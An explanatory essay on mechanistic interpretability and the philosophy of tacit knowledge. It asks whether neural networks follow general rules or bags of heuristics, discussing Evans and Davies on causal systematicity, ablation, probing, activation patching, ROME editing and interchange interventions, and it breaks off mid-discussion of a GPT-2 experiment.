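# Do neural networks follow general rules or bundles of heuristics? What interpretability studies show

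## Two ways a network can get the right answers

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are right, so the network's builders do not write out the steps for its task. This method works very well, but a network may answer thousands of arithmetic problems correctly while its builders cannot tell whether anything inside it corresponds to the rules of arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining the network's internal computations. Philosophers of mind and language had already asked much the same question about people, who speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

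### One task and three solutions

A test might cover the number of days in each year from 1901 to 2099. One system could look up each answer in a table with 199 entries.

Another network could use a few shortcuts. It answers 366 if the tens digit is even and the last digit is 0, 4 or 8, or if the tens digit is odd and the last digit is 2 or 6. It also answers 366 if the year ends in 20, 40, 60 or 80, although the first shortcut already covers those years. Otherwise it answers 365.

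Another system could apply to every year the Gregorian calendar rule, which gives a year 366 days if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

All of these systems score 199 out of 199, so no question about those years can tell them apart. Each shortcut is a heuristic, a narrow regularity between input and output that helps on some cases and covers only part of the task. Researchers call a system a bag of heuristics when many heuristics each add some support to an answer and no single procedure produces it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) set out the same options for language models that do arithmetic: a general algorithm, memorised answers, or a bag of heuristics.

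The table has a famous extreme version. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each exchange in a giant database. Language models are not literally like this, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out, since they produce text that their training data did not contain and can memorise only so much. For large models, then, the live dispute is mostly between shortcuts and procedures. Still, the table and the shortcuts have something in common. Both give different years their answers through different parts of the system, while the calendar rule sends every year through the same calculation. (Nothing prevents one network from mixing the two.)

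Real networks can differ this much internally even when they behave identically. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every point. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished skull. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network tends to distort the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained kind fractured, meaning that it uses several disconnected pieces where one mechanism could have been enough. They suspect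 that large language models have the same defect, but this is a conjecture based on networks that each draw one picture.

### Why the difference matters

The calendar systems give different results for the year 2100. The table has no entry for it, the shortcuts wrongly give 366 days, and the calendar rule correctly gives 365. The shortcuts are right again in 2104. Someone who knew the shortcuts could have predicted the error in 2100, which the perfect score alone gives no reason to expect.

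*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an image classifier labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training set carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test did not expose the problem.

The methods also differ in how much work it takes to correct them. If every leap year moved one year later, the table would need 98 corrections, 49 for the old leap years and 49 for the new. The calendar rule would need only one change, which is to subtract 1 from the year before applying it. An engineer would have to find and rewrite each of the shortcuts, and one who missed the redundant shortcut would still get 366 for 2020 and 2040.

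Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried a repair of this sort on the function y = |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number. They built one network by hand around the identity

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

in such a way that a single weight can change the slope on both sides of zero. They trained other networks on examples of the same function. These fitted the examples, but beyond the range of the examples they did not continue the pattern in any systematic way. Next came the repair: retraining on positive inputs alone, with the slope going from 1 to 0.25 and back, for 20 rounds. Lehman and Stanley then measured the damage on negative inputs, which the retraining had never included.

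Retraining harmed the hand-built network far less, but the size of this advantage depended on the kind of retraining. Large jumps in slope did more harm than small steps, and a saw-tooth target, which does not share the symmetry of |x|, eliminated the advantage. Changing a shared mechanism affects every case it handles, which helps only when the change suits the mechanism.

All the calendar systems conform to the Gregorian rule over the tested years, meaning they give the outputs the rule requires, whatever produces them. Conformity is a weak condition, because a network can conform to more than one rule at once. In an example of Budding's, a network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about the shape of the pupils. Explicit knowledge is the opposite extreme, as in a program with the rule written in its code. Budding takes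 an intermediate notion, tacit knowledge, from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an inner causal structure that mirrors the rule, and it need not be able to state the rule.

A network might answer "Paris" to many different prompts about the Eiffel Tower because it has memorised each prompt separately, or because a shared internal cause produces all the answers. Both kinds of network behave alike until they are altered. Altering one memorised link changes one answer, while altering the shared cause changes them all. Davies's main requirement, causal systematicity, is roughly that cases under one rule share such a cause.

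### From input to output

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The smaller Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, which makes its arithmetic easier to study.

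The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Any value the network computes along the way is called an activation.

Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted sum of their information to the current position's stream. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it".

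The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, n. Each neuron also has an output vector w, fixed after training, and the MLP adds to the stream the sum

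n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

over all its neurons. A strongly active neuron thus pushes the stream a long way in its own direction, and an inactive one leaves it alone.

After the last layer, the model converts the final state of the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because each component adds its output to the stream, the logit of any token is also a sum, apart from rescaling steps. Each attention head, each MLP and the original embedding contributes directly to it. The right answer may therefore get the highest logit through one component's large contribution or through small contributions from two hundred neurons, and the output looks the same either way.

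A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. It produces a prediction at every position, and to write a longer text the model appends the new token and runs again, as Lincroft and colleagues explain. A model that writes out its working can spread a calculation over many passes, but if it must give the answer to a sum as the next token, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass.

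An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that takes in one word at a time. Where a transformer's attention can go back to any earlier position, a standard LSTM has only the new word and the state it has carried over from the previous step. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the update for each memory cell:

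Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

Here C is the content of the cell at step t and C̃ is the candidate new content. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps almost all of its old content and adds almost nothing from the new word. Another gate controls how much of the content affects the output. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", an LSTM has to keep the information that "boys" is plural in its state through "car" until it reaches the verb.

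### Three tools and four bodies of evidence

Researchers have three basic tools for connecting these parts to behaviour, and the same example can illustrate all three. A good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that the network may not use it.

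In ablation, researchers remove a component, or fix its activation at a value such as zero, to see what behaviour is lost. If the model no longer gives "are" the higher probability after they set a unit to zero, that unit was helping with agreement in this sentence.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) focus on the form of activation patching that replaces activations in one run of a network with activations saved from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher might save an activation from "The key to the cabinet", copy it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet", and check whether the prediction shifts from "are" towards "is".

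Researchers can use interventions like these to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task.

Four bodies of evidence bear on whether networks contain anything like a rule:

- Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart small transformers that do modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, a case that Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, retell for philosophers.
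- Lakretz and colleagues switched off the units of an LSTM language model one at a time and tested whether it still matched verbs to their subjects.
- Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, then searched its activations for the state of the board and edited what they found.
- Nikankin and colleagues took four language models that answer prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and classified individual neurons by the numerical patterns that activate them.

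## What causal systematicity requires

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that people speak grammatically because they tacitly know the rules of their language. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. Speakers cannot say which set they use, and if two sets allow exactly the same sentences, nothing a speaker says can show which one it is. Budding explains this as a worry about guidance, because a linguist's rules may describe speech perfectly without giving the linguist any reason to think that they produce it.

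Martin Davies's standard came out of attempts to answer Quine by looking for differences in the causes of identical behaviour. The philosopher Gareth Evans set the pattern for these attempts in 1981, using a very small language.

### A language with one hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 possible sentences. The name a refers to John and F means "is bald", so Fa is true exactly when John is bald.

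A theory of meaning for this language has to give the conditions under which each sentence is true. One theory uses 100 axioms, or starting assumptions, one for each sentence. Another uses 20, ten of which specify what each name refers to, for example that a refers to John. The other ten cover the predicates, for example that a sentence joining F to a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald. The axioms for a and F together entail that Fa is true if and only if John is bald. Both theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, and a competent speaker's judgements fit both.

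Evans answered by looking at the states that cause those judgements. A speaker who tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory has 20 such states, one for each word. Two of them work together whenever the speaker reacts to a sentence, and each helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows the 100-axiom theory has 100 states, one for each sentence. In a thin sense, anyone who understands all ten sentences about John has a disposition to take the name "a" as referring to John. Evans meant a "full-blooded" disposition, which requires one underlying state that causes all ten reactions.

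This difference affects how speakers learn and lose sentences. Ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate (Fa, Gb, Hc and so on) contain every word in the language. A speaker with the 20 states could in principle learn those ten and then understand the other 90 without further teaching, while a speaker with 100 separate states would still have to learn the other 90. If an illness destroyed the state for a, the first speaker would lose all ten sentences with that name at once. If it also destroyed the state for F, the speaker would lose 19 sentences rather than 20, because Fa contains both words.

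Evans did not think these states were beliefs. Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food which once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it away from the children, or eat a little every day to build up a tolerance, depending on their other beliefs and desires. The rat only ever avoids the food, so saying it has a "belief" adds nothing to saying it is disposed to avoid the food. A speaker's state for the name *a* is more like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker work out what sentences containing *a* mean.

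A blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), concludes that tacit knowledge in Evans's sense is not knowledge, because it has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts. Budding leaves that dispute aside and keeps the term for its use in causal explanation. The choice of term does not affect whether a network has one inner cause for a range of cases.

### Davies's definition

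Davies stated the idea in general form in a 1990 paper on connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks. For Davies, a process is causally systematic relative to a pattern shared by several input-output pairs if the steps from input to output have a common causal explanation that corresponds to the pattern. They have one if the system contains, in the words Budding quotes, "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them.

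By this definition, a system is causally systematic only relative to a chosen pattern. Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist sights with the name of the right city, using one mechanism for every answer about the Eiffel Tower and another for every answer about the Brandenburg Gate. The network is causally systematic relative to the pattern "prompts about the Eiffel Tower lead to Paris", but not relative to the wider pattern "prompts about a sight lead to its city", because it handles the two sights through separate mechanisms. The leap-year shortcuts are a similar case. Each is a common factor for the years it covers, but different shortcuts produce the answer of 366 days for 1908 and 1912.

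Davies requires that inputs and outputs have a semantic description, meaning that they register or represent something. The patterns that matter for tacit knowledge are patterns in what they represent. Prompts can also have the same number of letters, but no rule about tourist sights depends on letter count.

Sharing a part is not enough, because every answer a computer gives depends on its power supply, and the power supply is not a rule. In Budding's version of the requirement, a common factor must therefore take part in all the transitions of one type and in no others. If an experimenter changes the factor for the Eiffel Tower, every answer about the Eiffel Tower should change, and every answer about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same.

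Davies does not require the common factor to have a meaning that anyone can put into words. Budding follows him, though she thinks looking for such meanings is a promising line of research. In her account, tacit knowledge differs from explicit knowledge mainly in that finding a tacit rule takes experiments and interpretation.

### Two systems that read aloud

Davies's own example uses the sounds of letters in three-letter strings. Each position has five possible letters, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. Each rule gives the sound of one letter in one position, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 rules. The rule for b at the start of a string applies to 25 strings, since the other two letters can vary in 5 × 5 ways.

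Davies compares two systems, Syst and List, that pronounce all 125 strings correctly. Syst has a component for each of the 15 rules and uses three components for any string. List is listiform, meaning it has a separate entry for each string.

Damage affects Syst and List differently. If Syst loses its component for initial b, it goes wrong on 25 strings and still reads the other 100 correctly. If it also loses the component for one of the middle letters, it goes wrong on 45 in total, because five strings contain both letters. List loses one string for each entry it loses. An accident could destroy exactly the 25 entries that begin with b, but that would be a coincidence, whereas losing the component for initial b necessarily makes Syst go wrong on all 25 strings.

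The two also differ in how many changes a new pronunciation requires. If initial b should now sound like v, one change to Syst corrects all 25 affected strings, while List needs a separate change for each.

Syst is systematic only relative to the 15 patterns that its components match. If b can also come at the end of a string, Syst has one component for initial b and another for final b. It therefore handles the broader pattern, that b sounds the same everywhere, as a short list of separate cases.

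### Revision and the five per cent difference

Davies needed the point about revision because loss alone can mislead. He realized this in 1987 while fixing a flaw Wright had found in Evans's account.

The defect was that Evans's definitions relied on each other. For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows that the name a refers to John if the speaker is in a state that leads them, given tacit knowledge of what a predicate means, to judge correctly the sentence that joins the predicate to a. He defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, by what the speaker judges given tacit knowledge of what a name refers to. Wright granted that this interdependence reflects something true about how people understand words, but he thought that the description of a disposition should specify independently what it is a disposition to do, and when.

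Davies avoided the circle by mentioning only judgements about whole sentences. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter about how people understand pictures, sets out his condition. Suppose the axioms that give the meanings of the sentences s₁, …, sₙ also give the meaning of another sentence s. If someone tacitly knows the theory, the states that cause their judgements about s₁, …, sₙ must be enough to cause the right judgement about s. In the 20-axiom theory, the axioms behind Fa and Gb also give the meanings of Fb and Ga, so whatever makes a speaker understand the first two sentences must be enough for the other two, even if the speaker has never heard them.

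Davies then produced a counterexample to his own condition. In it, a person's brain stores the 100-axiom theory in 100 compartments, one statement in each. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid with a row for each of the ten names and a column for each of the ten predicates, and nutrients flow to them along the rows and columns. If a row closes, the person loses the ten sentences that share a name, just as someone with the 20 states would. This person has only a list of 100 statements but still meets the condition, because the open row for Harry and the open column for "is happy" are among the causes of judgements about other sentences, and together they are enough for "Harry is happy".

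Davies excluded such cases by also requiring that the same states explain how revising a judgement about one sentence leads to corresponding revisions in the others. Suppose the person decides that a refers to Jack, not John, and revises the statement about Fa. Only one compartment changes, so the person still takes the other nine sentences containing a to be about John. In someone with a single state for a, all ten would change together.

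The counterexample shows how ablation studies of neural networks can mislead. An ablation that ruins every case under a rule may have disabled a part that every case needs in order to run, like the nutrient supply, while the answers themselves are in separate places. Replacing one answer with another and seeing related answers change to match is much better evidence of a general rule.

Even so, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* expresses doubt that revision closes the gap, since somebody might invent an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision too. A crude version adds to the 100 compartments a clerk who, whenever one statement changes, rewrites the other nine in its row. Revisions now spread as they should, although the person still consults a separate statement for every sentence. Editing a network's weights directly largely rules out such a clerk, because the weights stay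 fixed while the network answers. Editing by retraining is a less reliable test, since training can change many separate entries at once.

Revision also answers the question in the title of Davies's 1987 paper, whether a five per cent difference can matter. The difference is between a theory with 20 axioms and one with 21. The longer theory has ten axioms for names, ten for predicates and one for combining them, which says that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. In the shorter theory, each predicate axiom includes its own version of that principle. Wright had noticed that Evans credited speakers with only 20 states even when the theory had 21 axioms. On Evans's definitions, a speaker with the right states for names and predicates already treats the combinations correctly, so the 21st axiom does not require another state.

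These two theories can be separated by how a speaker revises meanings, but not by how the speaker learns them, because every sentence learned already involves the principle of combination. Suppose that people start to use the same sentences about the past, so that Fa comes to mean that John was bald. A speaker with a separate state for combination can make this change once for all 100 sentences. A speaker with only 20 states has to make it ten times, once for each predicate, and could make it for some predicates but not others. The extra axiom therefore corresponds to a causal difference that an experiment could in principle detect.

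Wright also questioned why a theory that mirrors the causes should be a theory about meaning, and revision does not remove this objection. One could keep the 100-axiom theory and add a purely causal claim, for instance that a single brain state contributes to the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains *a*. This fits all the evidence about learning and loss without assuming that anybody knows what *a* refers to. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports the philosopher Alexander Miller's reply that if a theory must yield the right meanings to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state.

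Miller's reply may justify the name, but it does not show that Wright's alternative is wrong. This matters less for neural networks than it might seem, because under Wright's alternative one cause still serves all the sentences with a, and that is the part of Davies's standard that experiments on networks can test. But the objection does cast doubt on inferring that a component represents John, or the number 7, because many cases share it.

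Wright also objected that, if Evans were right, philosophers who write theories of meaning would need data on how people learn and lose words, which they had hardly used. He instead compared their work to explaining how pigeons find their way home. A theorist can first devise, by reasoning alone, a program that would turn what a pigeon can sense into a direction of flight. Finding out whether real pigeons embody the program is a later task that requires biology. Wright saw no reason why each item in the program should correspond to a single state of the bird.

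The comparison suits interpretability research fairly well, since researchers often write down a candidate algorithm before they look for it in a network. But two programs may send the pigeon in the same direction every time, so we need an account of what makes the bird embody one and not the other. Wright himself wrote that the idea of embodying information urgently needed clarification, and Davies's condition at least gives a definite answer.

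### Why Davies thought that networks fall short

Davies applied his standard to neural networks in 1989 and 1990, and concluded that those with distributed representations meet it only approximately. In such a network, many units represent each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things.

1. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a system must be causally systematic relative to it, so one common factor must take part in every case under the rule.
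2. A mechanism responds to the physical properties of its input, and meaning is not one of them. If a single mechanism is to handle all the inputs with a certain meaning, those inputs must share some property that determines what they cause. Davies calls this a syntactic property. (He does not mean grammar.)
3. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern of activation that stands for a thing varies with its context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" both involve coffee, but the patterns for coffee differ somewhat.
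4. So there is no one pattern, and hence no syntactic property, that all inputs about coffee share.
5. So different inputs about coffee may set off different causal processes, and the network has no strict common factor for them.

The third premise comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who described this variation in 1988. A conventional computer program, by contrast, uses the same symbol for coffee in every context. The philosopher Jürgen Schröder later objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables.

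The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because different patterns can still have an exact property in common. Suppose three units have the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) for coffee in one phrase and (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) in the other. A neuron that adds the first two and ignores the third outputs 1.0 both times. If the activations for tea are (0.2, 0.1, 0.6), the same neuron outputs 0.3, and a later mechanism can use this difference to treat both phrases about coffee alike and tea differently. Davies's premises don't settle whether a given network has a combination of activations like this. We have to examine the network to find out, and a successful probe is one sign that it does.

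Transformers also begin with something closer to a symbol than the third premise suggests. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, apart from any positional information, and context changes the vector only once the layers process it. Two prompts that contain the same token for "coffee" therefore share a property at the input. But prompts that refer to the same thing in different words, such as "the capital of France" and "the city on the Seine where the Eiffel Tower stands", may not share any relevant token.

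### Budding's reply and the edited Eiffel Tower

Budding accepts Davies's conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity unchanged, but relaxes the third, on syntactic properties, which she finds too strict for language models. Her version requires only that the model place inputs with similar meanings near one another in its vector space, so that it can recognise them as similar and send them through the same mechanism. The inputs need not share an identical property. She attributes their closeness to the embedding layer, which gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

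Nearness of this kind could help a shared mechanism work, but it does not show that one exists. For evidence of one, Budding turns to a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-J, an early large language model.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model keeps a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Using a method they call causal tracing, they corrupted the network's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers were important. They proposed that these MLPs work like a key-value store, taking the name of a thing as the key and returning its properties as the value.

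Next they changed the store. Their technique, rank-one model editing, alters the weights of one MLP so that the key for the Eiffel Tower returns a new value, one that leads the model to answer "Rome". The arithmetic of a rank-one change is simple enough to follow. The MLP adds the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … to the residual stream. When the model reaches the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the list of activations n₁, n₂, … is the key and the sum is the value. The edit takes a single vector u, the difference between the desired value and the old one, and adds some multiple cᵢ of it to each neuron's output vector:

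wᵢ → wᵢ + cᵢu

For any input whatever, the sum then changes by

(c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …) u

With suitable multiples, the bracket equals 1 for the key the researchers are editing and is near 0 for the keys of most other things. So a prompt that produces almost the same activations as the original gets almost the whole change, and a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate gets very little.

Meng and colleagues measured generalization, the extent to which paraphrases of the edited fact also change, and specificity, the extent to which unrelated facts stay the same. Budding notes that both would be 100 per cent if the network were causally systematic for all inputs. She describes generalization as high and specificity as relatively high, but neither as perfect. The effects of an edit could extend well beyond the wording of the edited sentence. After one edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin,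 the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the MLP is a kind of common factor. The evidence shows revision rather than loss, which is the sort needed in Davies's nutrient case. The shortfall from 100 per cent may mean that some edits missed the common factor. It may also mean that the factors for different facts overlap, since networks often use the same units for several purposes.

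A more serious doubt comes from a 2023 replication by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had picked out. If editing any of several layers can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a successful edit in one of them hardly shows that the fact was stored there. Budding concludes that causal tracing may not locate common factors reliably, and that a common factor may span several layers.

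The formula for the edit helps explain how this could happen. The edit affects any paraphrase that produces activations close to those of the original prompt, whether or not the old answer came from that MLP. A rank-one edit can therefore add a new common cause at a point that all the prompts pass through, and override whatever used to produce "Paris". Its success is good evidence that the model brings different wordings of one fact together somewhere, as Budding's relaxed condition requires, but weaker evidence that a single mechanism produced the original answers. A stricter test would use values that the network computes itself. In interchange interventions, for example, researchers copy a state from one run into another and compare the result with the prediction of a proposed rule.

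### Does the weaker condition still exclude lists?

Davies wanted his standard to exclude systems like List, which conform to a rule but have a separate cause for every case. Requiring only that similar inputs have nearby vectors would not exclude them. An engineer could give List's 125 strings vectors that lie close together when the strings share letters, then attach a separate detector to each vector. The inputs would be well organised, but each string would still have its own cause. Likewise, the compartments in the nutrient case are already arranged in rows and columns, but this arrangement does not meet the standard either.

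Budding's account still excludes List because it keeps the requirement of causal systematicity. But that requirement is now the only one that can exclude a system, so in practice the verdict depends on how good the interventions are. Under Davies's strict condition, there was no need to look for a common factor when the inputs shared no syntactic property. Budding requires only that inputs be near each other, which is a matter of degree, and she gives no threshold for how near they must be or how far generalization may fall below 100 per cent. This imprecision seems acceptable, because the strict condition would have ruled out networks on the basis of an invalid inference, without any examination of what they do.

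The choice of pattern is a bigger difficulty in extending her example to rules. In the editing experiment, all the prompts that ought to change together express one fact. The model may well be causally systematic relative to that pattern, but a store with one key for each landmark is still a look-up table. It could hardly be anything else for this subject, because no rule determines a building's city from its name.

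Addition has a rule, but a network could answer sums without using it. The network might send "2 + 3", "two plus three" and "the sum of 2 and 3" through one shared entry that returns 5, and have a separate entry for each other pair of numbers it has seen. Editing an entry would change the answer to every paraphrase of that sum and leave other sums alone, so the network would get excellent scores for generalization and specificity. It would be causally systematic relative to each sum but List relative to addition.

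## Experiments that can reveal a shared cause

A network that adds and a network that stores a separate entry for every sum can give the same answers and handle rewording equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene on them and know what to measure. Four questions based on Davies's definition help with this, though Davies did not list them himself.

- **Breadth:** does the same component help to produce all the cases under the pattern?
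- **Selectivity:** does disturbing that component leave other cases alone?
- **Control:** does setting the component to another value produce the output that the rule predicts?
- **Coverage:** how much of the behaviour does the component leave unexplained?

Suppose one component seems to signal when to carry a 1 into the tens column. Disabling it should make the network answer 32 for 17 + 25 and 42 for 38 + 14 (breadth), but the network should still answer 37 for 12 + 25 (selectivity). Activating the component during 12 + 25 should change the answer to 47 (control). If the component accounts for nine carries in ten, something else in the network must handle the rest (coverage).

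Breadth and selectivity come from the requirement that a common factor take part in all transitions of one type and in no others. Control comes from Davies's point about revision. Coverage is a practical addition, because measurements on real networks are rarely exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

### What behaviour and probes can show

The easiest experiment is to test the network on inputs that were not in its training data. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) explain why success on such a test is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. They distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly, from representational systematicity, which is having internal representations whose structure makes this possible. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people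 who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because their mental representations are systematic. Most benchmarks that cite this argument test only behavioural systematicity.

How much the test inputs differ from the training data also matters. Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 that a system is weakly systematic if it handles new combinations in which every word keeps a position it had in training, and strongly systematic if it handles words in positions they never had. A benchmark called SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", built from 13 words. One version withholds commands at random. Even with 98 per cent withheld, each test command without an "and" still appears in the training data about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity. A harder version withholds every combination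 that contains a particular word, but other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks can produce a good score on SCAN.

Failure on new inputs is also ambiguous, because one part of a network may treat all the cases alike while a later part introduces the error. Behaviour on new inputs can rule out a simple lookup table, which has no entry for them, but it cannot isolate a component, so it does not directly answer any of the four questions.

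A probe suggests where to look, but it can decode information that the network doesn't use. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples even though it plays no role in the pond. Decoding information from brains has the same limitation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

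One experiment is to erase the information a probe reads and check whether the network performs worse. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on from the activations, train another probe on what is left, and repeat. If the network then does worse, it was probably using the information. But this doesn't show whether one component uses the information for all the cases or many components each use it for a few.

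### Ablation and backup components

Ablation tests breadth and selectivity directly, but it can mislead in two ways. It can make a list look like a rule, as in Davies's nutrient case. It can also exaggerate what a part does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly because it disrupted other circuits downstream. Permanent damage to the same region impaired their singing only temporarily.

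The opposite error comes from backup components, which do little until another component fails. When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. A component that helps with every case may therefore seem to matter for only a few.

The natural remedy is to disable the suspected backup as well. Neuroscientists did this with mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When they silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered because either hemisphere could restore the other, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended.

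If a network has two copies of a mechanism and each handles every case, both are still shared mechanisms, so having a backup does not make the network a list of heuristics. A backup would count as a list only if it had separate parts for separate cases.

Testing for selectivity is complicated because neurons often serve several purposes. As Millière and Buckner point out, ablating one may therefore disturb cases unrelated to the rule. A distinct common factor may still exist, spread across many neurons.

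### Testing a hidden unit for a partial sum

Patching can test whether an activation controls the output, because it replaces the activation's value instead of destroying it. But copying a late activation from one run to another may carry over the finished answer, however the network reached it. To learn about the steps, a researcher needs to predict a result that would occur only if the network used a particular intermediate step.

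In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show how to derive such predictions. They write down an algorithm that might explain the network, then match each of its variables to a location in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on those locations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables. They test this with interchange interventions, which set a location to the value it takes on one input, the source, while the network processes another input, the base.

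Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds three digits, x, y and z, by first computing x + y and then adding z, and that one hidden unit carries x + y. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the proposed algorithm, replacing the partial sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. So the researcher copies the unit's activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network answers 12.

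An answer of 12 is encouraging, but other hypotheses predict it too. A different source separates them:

| What the unit carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers run many such pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

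IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s) ]

D is the set of pairs of a base input b and a source input s, and |D| is the number of pairs. N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b when location L is set to the value it takes on s. A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when its variable V is set to the value it takes on s. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, so the IIA is the share of pairs on which they match. A strict causal abstraction requires an IIA of 100 per cent for every variable.

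A network can get a perfect score and still rely on a lookup table. The location could have several units that hold x and y separately, without adding them, and the later layers could look up each of the 1,000 possible triples in a table. If 4 and 5 are copied into that location and the base input's third number is 3, the network looks up (4, 5, 3) and finds 12, and every other interchange succeeds in the same way. Causal abstraction allows this because an abstraction may ignore differences between network states, such as the difference between holding 4 and 5 and holding 3 and 6.

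Checking whether 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 produce exactly the same state across the whole location can rule out this table. If they do, and x and y affect the output only through that location, the later layers cannot treat the two sums differently. They might still use a table, but it would need only 190 entries, one for each combination of a partial sum from 0 to 18 and a final digit.

### What a score of 70 per cent means

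In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the three possible partial sums and the total.

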